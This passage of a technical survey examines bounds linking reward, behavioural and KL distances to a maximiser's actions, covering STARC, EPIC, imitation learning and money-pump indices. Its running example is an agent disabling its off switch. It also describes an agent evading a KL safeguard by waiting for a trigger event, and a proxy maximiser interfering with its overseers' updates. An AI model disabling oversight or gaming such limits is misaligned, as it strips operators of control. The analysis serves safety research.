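The second step divides the result by a measure of its size, such as the difference in value between the best and worst policies. A function that is zero everywhere stays unchanged. The third step measures an ordinary distance between the two standardised functions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper on inferring rewards from behaviour, scales each function to length 1 and takes half the Euclidean distance between them, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

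A STARC distance of zero means that the two functions rank all policies in the same order. In the off-switch example, the agent makes only one decision. Disabling the switch is better by 0.04 without the penalty of 0.05, and worse by 0.01 with it. Standardising removes the sizes of these differences and leaves only their opposite signs. The two functions are therefore at distance 1, the maximum, although their utility distance is only 0.05. All functions of the plant's final condition that favour a full run are at distance zero from one another, which is why the probability of intervention made no difference to the threshold of 0.4.

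### What STARC guarantees

Let R₁ be the intended reward function and R₂ the agent's, with V₁ and V₂ the corresponding values, and let d be the STARC distance between them. Skalse and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound on the harm that can result from using R₂ in place of R₁. For the upper bound, there is a constant A such that whenever R₂ favours policy π₂ over π₁ or is indifferent between them,

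V₁(π₁) − V₁(π₂) ≤ A · d · (max V₁ − min V₁).

The last factor is the range of values that policies can achieve under R₁. The proof applies the 2δ argument to the standardised functions, then converts the result back to the original scale. The bound covers every improvement under R₂, including those made by an agent that stops well short of the maximum.

For the lower bound, there is a positive constant B such that, for some pair of policies where R₂ favours π₂ or is indifferent,

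V₁(π₁) − V₁(π₂) ≥ B · d · (max V₁ − min V₁).

A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. But the constants depend on the environment, and a large A would make the upper bound uninformative. The lower bound shows only that a harmful change exists, and a given agent might never make it. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions.

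It is debatable whether losses should be measured against the range of achievable values. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss matters in proportion to what the agent could have gained. By that measure, leaving the off switch alone is a total failure under the original plant utility, because it loses the full 0.04 between the best and worst policies. The measure is good for predicting the agent's choice, but less good for judging harm when the scale has a fixed meaning, since a plant that achieves 0.96 out of 1 is far from a disaster.

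### How STARC compares with EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) had earlier proposed the EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. EPIC removes potential shaping, computes the correlation ρ between the two reward functions over a chosen sample of transitions between states, and takes √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance. Unlike STARC, it requires no information about how the environment responds to actions.

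An agent may end up in a different environment from the one in which developers tested it. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, while the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is available, the agent chooses it, as the user would want. If A becomes unavailable, the agent chooses C, the user's least preferred option. A test run only while A was available would miss the error.

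Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal for reward function R_B loses at most

16 · K · ‖R_A‖ · D / (1 − γ)

under R_A, where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖ is the overall size of R_A. K reflects how well the sample covers what the agents do. If an optimal policy makes some transition 50 times as often as the sample does, K must be at least 50.

STARC's analysis shows this guarantee is weaker than it looks. The norm ‖R_A‖ can be large even when the choice of policy hardly affects the total reward, so a loss that is small compared with ‖R_A‖ may be the largest loss possible. Skalse and colleagues construct pairs of reward functions whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily small, yet maximising one gives the lowest achievable value under the other. They also show that the EPIC distance can be positive between two functions that rank policies identically in every environment.

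This limitation arises partly because the distance is meant to apply across environments. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect and all policies are equally good.

STARC's practical advantage looks more modest. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, and the most comparable STARC metric's was 0.856. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movement, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions and 1.71 between a function and its negative. The true distances were 0 and 2, so the estimates were in the right order, but 0.90 is a large error for identical preferences. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025)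 adapts EPIC to data that contain only a few of the possible transitions, as is common in practice.

### When the error is small only on average

The 2δ bound requires the two functions to be close on every outcome, but developers who train a reward function from data can usually check only its average error on a sample.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to show how this can go wrong. The task was to steer a point around a wall to a goal. Mirage matched the true reward everywhere except near one distant state, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. Random exploration rarely reached that state, and an expert heading for the goal was even less likely to reach it. The table compares Mirage with a reward function learned directly from examples of the true reward ("Regress"). The last column gives the true return of an agent trained on each. Higher is better,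 and an agent trained on the true reward achieved −5.19.

| Reward function | EPIC distance, random data | EPIC distance, expert data | EPIC distance, mixed data | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regress | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On random or expert data, Mirage looked closer to the truth than Regress did. The problem showed up only on a mixture of random and expert data, in which the agent often got round the wall and then strayed from the goal.

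If every transition makes up at least a fraction p of the data, an average error of ε means that no transition can have an error larger than ε/p. A low average error therefore guarantees a low loss, but only if it is much smaller than p. For any fixed average error, a sufficiently rare transition can have a huge error. If the average error is 0.001, the learned reward could be wrong by 2 on a transition that makes up 1/2,000 of the data, and an agent that maximises the learned reward will seek out that transition if the error makes it look attractive.

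*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives a version of this result for agents that learn from a fixed set of data. If the average squared error is ε, and C limits how far the agent's choices can depart from the data, no learning method can avoid a loss of order √(C × ε) in the worst case. With an average squared error of 0.0001, a typical error is about 0.01, but if C is 2,500, the unavoidable loss is of order 0.5. A particular system may do much better than this worst case.

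The outcome also depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If large errors are common enough, the options that score highest on the measure owe their scores mostly to error. Pushing the measure higher then becomes useless for the true goal (the weak form of the law) or harmful to it (the strong form).

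*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the relationship between error and goal matters. In one of its examples, large errors tend to occur where the true goal scores low, and maximising the measure minimises the goal. These examples don't contradict the 2δ bound, because their errors have no upper limit.

### Omitted features

A utility function may also be wrong because it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better for the person, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot keeps raising the proxy towards its maximum.

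They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it, use the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and raise the proxy further.

The outcome need not be terrible, since the minimum may be tolerable. A second theorem identifies when utility can fall below any given level. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns are a typical cause, because each further gain in the attributes the proxy mentions adds less utility relative to the resources it uses, while losses in the other attributes become more serious.

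Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so that utility is 16, and that none of the four can fall below 0. As the system shifts resources evenly towards the proxy, utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and diversity and well-being are at 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy included.

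The proxy in this example isn't close to the true utility function, so the example doesn't show that any small error in a utility function leads to disaster. The difference between the two is the sum of diversity and well-being, which ranges from 0 to 14.1. Adding a constant of 7.07 to the proxy halves the largest difference without affecting the robot's choices, and the 2δ bound then allows a loss of up to 14.1. The actual loss is 5.9, compared with the best total of 20. If the omitted attributes could fall without limit, the distance would be infinite and the bound would give no guarantee. The proxy is dangerous because it looks good near the starting point, where gains in the proxy are also gains in utility.

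More recent work shows that including every attribute in the utility function isn't enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a function that increases with both the number of meals prepared and customer satisfaction, but whose highest achievable value requires sacrificing satisfaction completely. The paper establishes conditions under which catastrophe is possible for a wide class of environments and alignment tests. It doesn't estimate how likely catastrophe is, which would require assumptions about which wrong functions a system is likely to learn.

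Rewarding something that should have been only a means can be just as harmful. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the final goal earns a large reward of M, but the agent must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. If staying at an intermediate goal earns an average proxy reward of M/20, the agent stays there forever. With a wait of 1,000 steps, for example, pursuing the final goal earns only about M/1,000 per step, so staying put is about 50 times better under the proxy reward. The error is small compared with the largest reward but much larger than the average reward the agent could achieve. STARC divides by the range of achievable values to catch errors of this kind.

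Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies for omitted features. In the first, the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute constant. It can then safely increase a proxy that matches the person's utility under that restriction, but it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of attributes. In the second, the person updates the proxy at regular intervals so that it always mentions the attributes that currently matter most. They prove that this produces steady improvement near each new starting point if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. The robot must also not interfere with the updates, though maximising the current proxy may give it a reason to do so.

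## What follows if an agent behaves almost exactly like a maximiser?

If an agent's behaviour is close to a maximiser's over whole histories, the agent will probably do anything the maximiser would probably do. This makes behavioural distance the most useful of the four measures for predicting actions. But closeness over whole histories is hard to establish, because tests usually check single choices in familiar situations, and closeness on those choices implies much less about what the agent will do.

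### How probabilities carry over

Let P(h) be the probability of a complete history h under the agent's policy, and P\*(h) its probability under a maximiser's policy in the same environment. The behavioural distance between the two policies is

d = max |P(E) − P\*(E)| = ½ Σ |P(h) − P\*(h)|,

where the maximum is over all events E and the sum is over all complete histories h. An event is any set of histories, such as those in which the agent seizes power. The two expressions are equal because the event with the largest difference consists of every history that is more probable under P than under P\*.

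If d is at most δ, then for every event E

P\*(E) − δ ≤ P(E) ≤ P\*(E) + δ.

If a maximiser would seize power with probability 0.95, an agent at distance 0.1 from it would seize power with probability at least 0.85. This bound doesn't depend on what the agent wants, or on whether it wants anything.

Reassuring facts about the maximiser also carry over, but less usefully. If the maximiser causes a disaster once in a million histories, an agent at distance 0.01 from it may cause one in a hundred. That raises the probability of disaster by only about 0.01 but makes disasters 10,000 times as common.

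The comparison must be with a particular maximiser, because every policy maximises some utility function. Even a fixed utility function may have several optimal policies. If disabling the off switch and leaving it alone had equal expected utility, one maximiser would always disable it and another never would, so an agent could be close to only one of them.

### The bound on value

Suppose all utilities lie between u_min and u_max. For each history, take the smaller of P(h) and P\*(h). These add up to 1 − d, and this shared part of the two distributions contributes equally to both values. Only a probability of d is left over on each side. At worst, the maximiser gets u_max there and the agent gets u_min, so

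V\* − V(π) ≤ d × (u_max − u_min).

An agent at distance δ from a maximiser is ε-optimal, with ε equal to δ times the range of utilities. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use a similar bound for systems that learn by copying an expert. In their version, the learner's loss is at most the range of total reward times the probability that the learner and the expert ever choose different actions.

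If utilities are unbounded, so is the loss. Suppose an accident reduces utility by 1,000 units. An agent that copies the maximiser 99% of the time and otherwise causes an accident loses about 10 units on average, although its distance from the maximiser is only 0.01.

Low regret, conversely, implies similar behaviour only when the regret is small compared with the margins of the choices involved, so regret and behavioural distance can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose the plant in the off-switch example can also be wrecked, with utility 0. One agent copies the maximiser 90% of the time and wrecks the plant the other 10%. A second agent always leaves the switch alone, so its histories never match those of the maximiser, which always disables the switch. The first agent is closer to the maximiser in behaviour but has higher regret.

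| Agent | Behavioural distance | Distance if only the plant's final condition counts | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the maximiser 90% of the time, otherwise wrecks the plant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always leaves the switch alone | 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The agent that wrecks the plant is much closer to the maximiser when we compare actions, but further away when we compare results. The middle column shows that this difference comes from what the histories record. If they recorded only whether the plant ran to the end, stopped early or was wrecked, the second agent would differ from the maximiser only in the 5% of cases where the operators intervene. But we could then no longer use the distance to predict whether an agent disables its off switch, because the histories would not include that action.

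### Small errors at each step

An agent's individual choices are much easier to check than its distribution over whole histories. Research on imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's demonstrations, has produced a detailed theory of how errors in individual choices add up. We can apply that theory here by treating a maximiser as the expert.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell proved earlier. Suppose that each of T steps incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and that the expert never randomises. If the agent chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the steps, in the situations that the expert encounters, then the agent's total loss is at most T²ε more than the expert's.

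One factor of T comes from the number of chances to go wrong. The probability that the agent ever departs from the expert's path is at most T × ε, which also limits the behavioural distance. The other factor arises because one departure may take the agent somewhere the expert never goes, where it has learned nothing useful and may incur the maximum loss of 1 at every remaining step.

With an ε of 0.001 and 100 steps, the behavioural distance is at most 0.1 and the extra loss at most 10, out of a possible 100. With 1,000 steps, the limit on the distance is 1, which any agent would meet. If the errors are independent, the agent makes at least one in about 63% of 1,000-step histories. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) limits the extra loss over T steps to the smaller of T and T²ε, since no agent can lose more than 1 per step.

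The bound is tight. In the worst case, the agent makes all its errors at the first step and never recovers. Ross and colleagues also describe an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a system learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use has to rely on its own last prediction. By the formula they give, a 1% error rate in training can lead to about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100, where one might have expected one.

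Errors do less damage when the expert could recover from them. Suppose we measure ε in the situations that the agent itself gets into, and that one wrong action adds at most u to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the agent's extra loss is then at most u × T × ε. If u is 2, the extra loss over 100 steps falls from 10 to 0.2. Their training method, DAgger, achieves this by repeatedly running the learner and asking the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached. But when an action can't be undone, as is the case for many actions that matter for safety, u can be as large as T and the improvement disappears.

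Foster and colleagues show that a different way of training can avoid the accumulation. Their learner minimises the logarithmic loss, which penalises it according to how improbable it considered the expert's actions. Added up over a history, this loss measures how improbable the whole sequence of actions was, so the training fits whole histories. If the expert never randomises, the learner's loss of value is, with probability at least 1 − p, at most

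8R × log(2N/p) / n,

where R is the range of total reward, N is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. With R = 1, a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and p = 0.05, the limit is about 0.014, whether each demonstration lasts ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof relies on the fact that the probability that the learner and the expert ever choose differently is the same whichever of them is in control, because their histories are identical until they first differ. It therefore doesn't matter that the demonstrations came from the expert. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's loss of value did not grow with the length of the task when total reward was kept on the same scale.

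This result holds only if the expert's own policy is among those the learner can choose. The policies must also use the same parameters at every step, or N grows with the length of the task. If the expert randomises, the loss falls only with the square root of the number of demonstrations. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines what happens when the learner can't represent the expert exactly. Errors can then accumulate again under the logarithmic loss, and computationally efficient methods can only partly reduce this accumulation. An agent that learns to copy a true maximiser usually won't be able to represent it exactly, because exact maximisation is infeasible in a complicated world.

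### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

Per-step bounds still apply only to agents whose errors we can measure in relevant situations. An agent may match a maximiser perfectly in every situation it met in training and do anything in others. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, points out that standard training on demonstrations covers the situations the demonstrator reached, and that a slightly misaligned grasp can take a robot outside them.

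Suppose developers test the plant agent in a simulation with no off switch, and its behavioural distance from a maximiser there is zero. The test doesn't show what the agent will do in the real plant, which has a switch. The agent might disable the switch, as the maximiser does, or leave the switch alone, in which case the distance there is 1.

Rare situations cause a similar problem. If the agent does the opposite of the maximiser in a situation that arises in one test in 1,000, this adds only 0.001 to the distance measured in testing. If the same situation arises half the time in use, the distance in use is at least 0.5. A distance measured in testing is evidence about use only to the extent that situations arise about as often in use as in testing.

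### Closeness in KL divergence

Machine learning researchers often compare policies by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an agent's distribution P and a reference distribution Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(h) × log(P(h)/Q(h)), summed over all complete histories h.

The divergence measures how strongly, on average, the agent's behaviour favours the hypothesis that it is following its own policy over the hypothesis that it is following the reference policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the chain rule, which states that the divergence between whole histories equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the agent's own histories. The divergence is infinite if the agent sometimes does something that the reference policy never does.

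A small KL divergence implies a small behavioural distance, by Pinsker's inequality (d ≤ √(KL/2)). For example, a divergence of 0.02 nats limits the distance to 0.1. KL divergence also gives a tighter limit on the probability of rare events than the distance does. If the divergence is 0.1 nats, an event with a probability of one in a million under the reference policy has a probability of at most about 0.012 under the agent's policy, compared with a limit of 0.22 from Pinsker's inequality alone.

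Larger divergences permit much bigger departures from the reference policy. If an agent always does something that the reference policy does with probability q, and otherwise behaves the same way, its divergence is log(1/q). A divergence of 10 nats therefore allows the agent to always do something that the reference policy does about once in 22,000 times.

Developers mostly use KL to keep an AI system close to a trusted policy and away from the maximiser of an imperfect reward. They train the system to maximise reward minus β times its KL divergence from a base policy, which for language models is usually the model before this stage of training. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution, which multiplies the base policy's probability for each option by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

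Suppose the base policy disables the off switch 1% of the time, and disabling it is worth 0.04 more than leaving it alone. If β is 0.1, the trained agent disables the switch about 1.5% of the time. If β is 0.01, it does so about 36% of the time, and if β is 0.001, practically always. If the base policy never disables the switch, neither does the trained agent, however small β is.

Limiting the behavioural distance instead would not have this advantage. If the trusted policy never touches the switch and the permitted distance is 0.1, the agent's best policy is to disable the switch 10% of the time. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that, under such a limit, only actions that are optimal for the reward become more probable than under the base policy. They conclude that KL is the better safeguard, but also show how it can fail.

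### How a small divergence can permit very different outcomes

In practice, the base policy only imitates people whom developers trust, so an agent can be close to the base policy without being close to those people. Suppose the human operators never disable the switch, but an imitator trained on limited data does so with probability 0.01. The operators' divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the operators.

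The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave. It gives shorter programs more initial weight, with each extra bit halving the weight. Any hypothesis about the operators has an amended version, which adds that they will maximise the reward once event E happens. If E has never happened, both versions have predicted everything equally well, so past data cannot favour either. If the amendment takes 100 extra bits, the amended hypotheses together keep a weight of at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

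An agent can exploit this by waiting for E and then maximising the reward almost perfectly. The switch adds at most 100 bits (about 69 nats) to its divergence from the imitator, however long it keeps maximising. Over a million actions, that averages less than 0.0001 nats per action. The actual length of the amendment depends on how complicated the reward function and the event are, and on how precisely the agent must approach the maximum, but not on how safely the operators behaved. A new event is easy to find, since the arrival of a particular date is enough. More training data makes the simplest new events more complicated, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

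The ideal imitator is uncomputable, so an experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. Mixtral wrote a conversation between a teacher and a student. A trained agent took over the teacher's lines and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. When its divergence from Mixtral was limited to 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments), the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which scored a safe 0.5 out of 1.

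The agent used most of its permitted divergence from Mixtral at the start. Once a conversation contained several silences, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did this less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model's better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents. Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the limit didn't make the silences less frequent. A low average divergence per token therefore gives little assurance of safety, and a safety limit has to apply to the whole history.

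The teacher's silence is bad but hardly catastrophic. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak to show the full failure. They also acknowledge that in the theorem the behaviour is simple because it is optimal, whereas silence was simple for a different reason. The experiment still supports the claim that an agent can easily steer an imitator into a simple pattern that people would almost never produce.

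KL limits can also fail when the reward contains extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if large errors are common enough, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward while doing no more good than the base model. For example, suppose a set of worthless outputs has a mistaken reward of 100 million and a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ under the base policy. Raising their probability to 0.0001 adds 10,000 to the expected reward but only about 0.003 nats to the KL divergence. If large errors are rare enough, loosening the KL penalty increases the true utility. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with this more favourable case, but they warn that future ones may not be.

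Cohen and colleagues propose a deliberately pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and uses the remaining probability for asking a person for help. As long as the truth is among the plausible hypotheses, an agent's divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which introduced the imitator, proves that the imitator's own divergence from the person grows at most in proportion to t^(2/3) after t steps. The average per step therefore goes to zero, though the total may keep growing. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator.

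In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another doubted that past behaviour is a much worse guide to new situations than past reward. The reply was that people can happily reward a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. This is a real drawback of the approach, and Cohen and colleagues accept that ruling out radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

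### From similar behaviour to similar goals

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. It requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the reward function determines the policy. One common model assumes that the agent is optimal. Another, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value if the agent acts optimally afterwards. The agent therefore chooses better actions more often, and it makes fewer mistakes when β is higher. Real agents fit such models only approximately, so the inference is reliable only if a small error in the model causes a small error in the inferred reward function.

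Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that for a wide class of models, predicting an agent's policies almost exactly does not guarantee that the inferred reward function is close to the true one. They measure the error in the reward function by STARC distance, which runs from 0 for the same ranking of policies to 1 for the opposite ranking. A model is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if the inferred reward function is within ε of the true one whenever the agent's policies are within δ of those the model predicts and the model can account for the observed policy.

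They first show that a model has this property exactly when reward functions more than ε apart always lead to policies more than δ apart. Their theorem then states that no continuous behavioural model meets this requirement for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. It has the following conditions:

- there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can reach every state;
- policies whose action probabilities are close enough count as close;
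- the possible reward functions include all those of some fixed overall size.

Boltzmann rationality is continuous, meaning that small changes in the reward function cause only small changes in the policy. This causes a problem in the off-switch example. With β = 1, the agent disables the switch with probability 0.51 if doing so is worth 0.04 more than leaving it alone, and with probability 0.49 if it is worth 0.04 less. The two reward functions are at STARC distance 1, yet the probabilities differ by only 0.02, so an observer whose model is wrong by that amount may conclude that the agent wants the opposite of what it does. Lowering the stakes can make the two policies arbitrarily close.

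Exact optimality isn't continuous, because an arbitrarily small change in reward can reverse the best choice. It also leaves the reward function partly undetermined, even when a perfect maximiser is perfectly observed. Except in the simplest case, with one state and two actions, different reward functions can have the same optimal policies but rank the remaining policies differently.

Slightly wrong assumptions about the agent's circumstances can be just as damaging. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the STARC error cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. The theorem requires that actions affect what happens next and that potential shaping doesn't change the model's predictions, as it doesn't in any of the standard models. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 can add any multiple of 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the inferred reward without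 changing the predicted behaviour. If the true factor is 0.98, this leaves a remainder of 0.01Φ(s′), which can outweigh the rest of the reward when multiplied by 1,000. A similar theorem covers small errors about how the environment responds to actions. But a wrong β in the Boltzmann model does no harm, because it affects only the scale of the inferred reward.

These theorems rule out guarantees over very broad classes of reward functions, but they don't show that large errors are typical. In the example, the two policies are similar because the agent's preference about the switch is weak relative to the randomness in its actions. With a β of 1,000, it would disable the switch almost always in one case and almost never in the other, so the policies would be too different for a small error to confuse them. Skalse and Abate suggest that narrowing the set of possible reward functions might avoid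 some of the negative results, as long as the set still includes the true one.

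## Is an agent that loses little to money pumps close to a maximiser?

Economists have shown that a consumer who loses little to money pumps is close to maximising some utility function, though it may not be the one we have in mind. If money has the same value to the consumer throughout, the amount a trader can extract equals the consumer's regret under the utility function that best fits their purchases. In other settings, an agent can lose nothing to any trader and still not maximise any utility function over outcomes.

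### How a trader profits from inconsistent purchases

Economists infer preferences from what people buy. Someone who buys one bundle of goods when another cost no more reveals that they like the first at least as much. If the other bundle was cheaper, they reveal a strict preference for the first. A revealed-preference cycle is a chain of these preferences that starts and ends at the same bundle and includes at least one strict preference.

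Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give an example with two goods, whose prices are 1 and 2 in the first period and 2 and 1 in the second. In each period, the consumer buys one unit of the cheaper good and two of the more expensive one.

| Period | Cost of one unit and two units | Cost of two units and one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (bought) | 4 |
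| 2 | 4 | 5 (bought) |

In each period the consumer pays 5 for one bundle when the other costs 4, so the two purchases form a cycle. A trader with a small stock of both goods can profit by selling the consumer the bundle they want for 5 in each period and buying the other on the market for 4. After two periods the trader's stock is back where it started, and the trader has made 2 out of the consumer's total spending of 10.

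The consumer never pays more than the market price and ends up with the bundles they would have bought anyway. The trader's profit is what the consumer could have saved by buying the same two bundles in the opposite order.

Purchases that contain no cycles satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). The economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when there is a continuous and increasing utility function under which the consumer always bought the best bundle available for the money they spent.

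### The money pump index and the CCEI

Federico Echenique, SangMok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed the money pump index in 2011. For a single cycle, it is the trader's profit divided by the consumer's spending on the purchases in the cycle. In the two-good example, it is 2/10, or 0.2. If there are several cycles, they recommended taking the mean or median of the cycles' indices. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives the example of a consumer with three purchases and three cycles. The cycles have indices of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.2, and the mean is about 0.19.

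Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) instead measures how far we have to shrink the consumer's budgets to remove every cycle. For a given number e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as evidence of a preference over another bundle only if that bundle cost at most e times what the consumer spent. As e falls, fewer purchases count as evidence. The CCEI is the largest e at which no cycle remains, so a higher score means more consistent choices.

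In the two-good example, the rejected bundle always cost 4/5 of what the consumer spent. The cycle remains for any e above 0.8. At e = 0.8, the consumer could only just have afforded the rejected bundle, so neither preference is strict and the cycle disappears. The CCEI is therefore 0.8.

Many empirical papers would describe this consumer as wasting 20% of their income. Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies a goal the consumer could have reached for less money. The goal can't be utility, because no utility function explains the choices. It could be buying the same bundles, but then the figure is often wrong. In his example, a consumer spends 1 in each of two periods, when the bundle bought in the other period would have cost 0.5 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The CCEI is 0.8, because breaking one link is enough to break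 the cycle. But swapping the purchases would have saved 0.7 out of 2, or 35%.

Echenique recommends a more careful interpretation. A CCEI of 0.8 means that, under some utility function, the consumer could never have done better while spending 20% less. But under every utility function, there is at least one purchase where they could have reached the same utility for almost 20% less.

### Why the trader's profit equals wasted utility

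Lanier and his co-authors consider the most that a trader can make from all of a consumer's purchases together. Let pᵗ be the prices in period t, xᵗ the bundle the consumer buys, and p · x the cost of bundle x at prices p. The trader's plan is a permutation σ, which reorders the purchases: in period t, the trader buys the bundle that the consumer buys in period σ(t). The total money pump is

TMP = max over σ of Σ pᵗ · (xᵗ − x^σ(t)).

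Now suppose that the consumer has a utility function U for goods, and that each unit of money is always worth one unit of utility to them. Buying x at prices p then gives them U(x) − p · x, which economists call quasilinear utility. The consumer's waste in a period is their regret under U. Let Q be the total waste under the utility function that makes it smallest:

Q = min over U of Σ [ max over x of (U(x) − pᵗ · x) − (U(xᵗ) − pᵗ · xᵗ) ].

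A third quantity, A, is the least overpayment. For any given U, it compares what the consumer spent in total with the smallest amount that would have bought the same total utility. Again we choose the U that makes the difference smallest. Lanier and colleagues prove that all three are equal:

TMP = Q = A.

In the two-good example, let the utility of a units of the first good and b of the second be the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b. Both bundles then have a utility of 4. No bundle costs less than its utility in either period, so the consumer's utility minus spending can be at most 0. They pay 5 for a utility of 4 in each period, so they waste 1 each time and 2 in total. They also overpay by 2, because they spend 10 on a total utility of 8 that they could have bought for 8. By the theorem, no other utility function would make the waste or the overpayment smaller than the trader's profit of 2.

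The proof that Q is at least TMP takes any utility function and any trader's plan. In each period, the consumer's best option is at least as good as buying the trader's bundle, so the waste is at least the utility minus cost of the trader's purchase, less that of the consumer's. When we add up these differences, the utilities cancel because the trader and the consumer buy the same bundles in a different order. Only the difference in cost remains, which is the trader's profit.

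The other direction starts from the trader's most profitable plan. Nobody can make money by reordering the trader's purchases under this plan, because otherwise a more profitable plan would exist. By an earlier theorem, there is therefore some quasilinear utility function under which the trader's purchase is the best one available in every period. Under that function, the consumer's waste equals the trader's profit. Lanier and colleagues include A by showing that, for every utility function, the overpayment lies between the trader's profit and the waste.

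### Which utility function, and what is money worth?

The theorem shows that exploitability is a kind of regret, measured under the best-fitting utility function. If an agent's total regret is at most ε under some particular quasilinear utility function, its regret under the best-fitting one can't be larger, so no trader of this kind can extract more than ε from it. But an agent that loses little to traders can still have high regret under a particular utility function. For example, a plant agent that always tried to get its plant switched off might be perfectly consistent and lose nothing to traders, but it would do as badly as possible by the plant's utility function.

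Under some conditions, the best-fitting function is also the true one. Lanier and colleagues consider a consumer who maximises a quasilinear utility function but gets the prices wrong, for instance by relying on old ones. If the prices the consumer has in mind have the same long-run distribution as the real ones, the best-fitting function converges to the consumer's true utility function as the number of purchases grows.

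They also calculate the waste in a simple model of price changes and compare it with what a consumer who ignores prices could save by buying the same goods as cheaply as possible. If 90% of any departure from the average price carries over to the next period, a consumer who always uses the previous period's prices wastes 10% of that possible saving. If prices in different periods are independent, the same consumer wastes all of it. This model covers only one kind of error. An agent whose mistakes systematically favour some outcomes could have a best-fitting function quite unlike its real goals.

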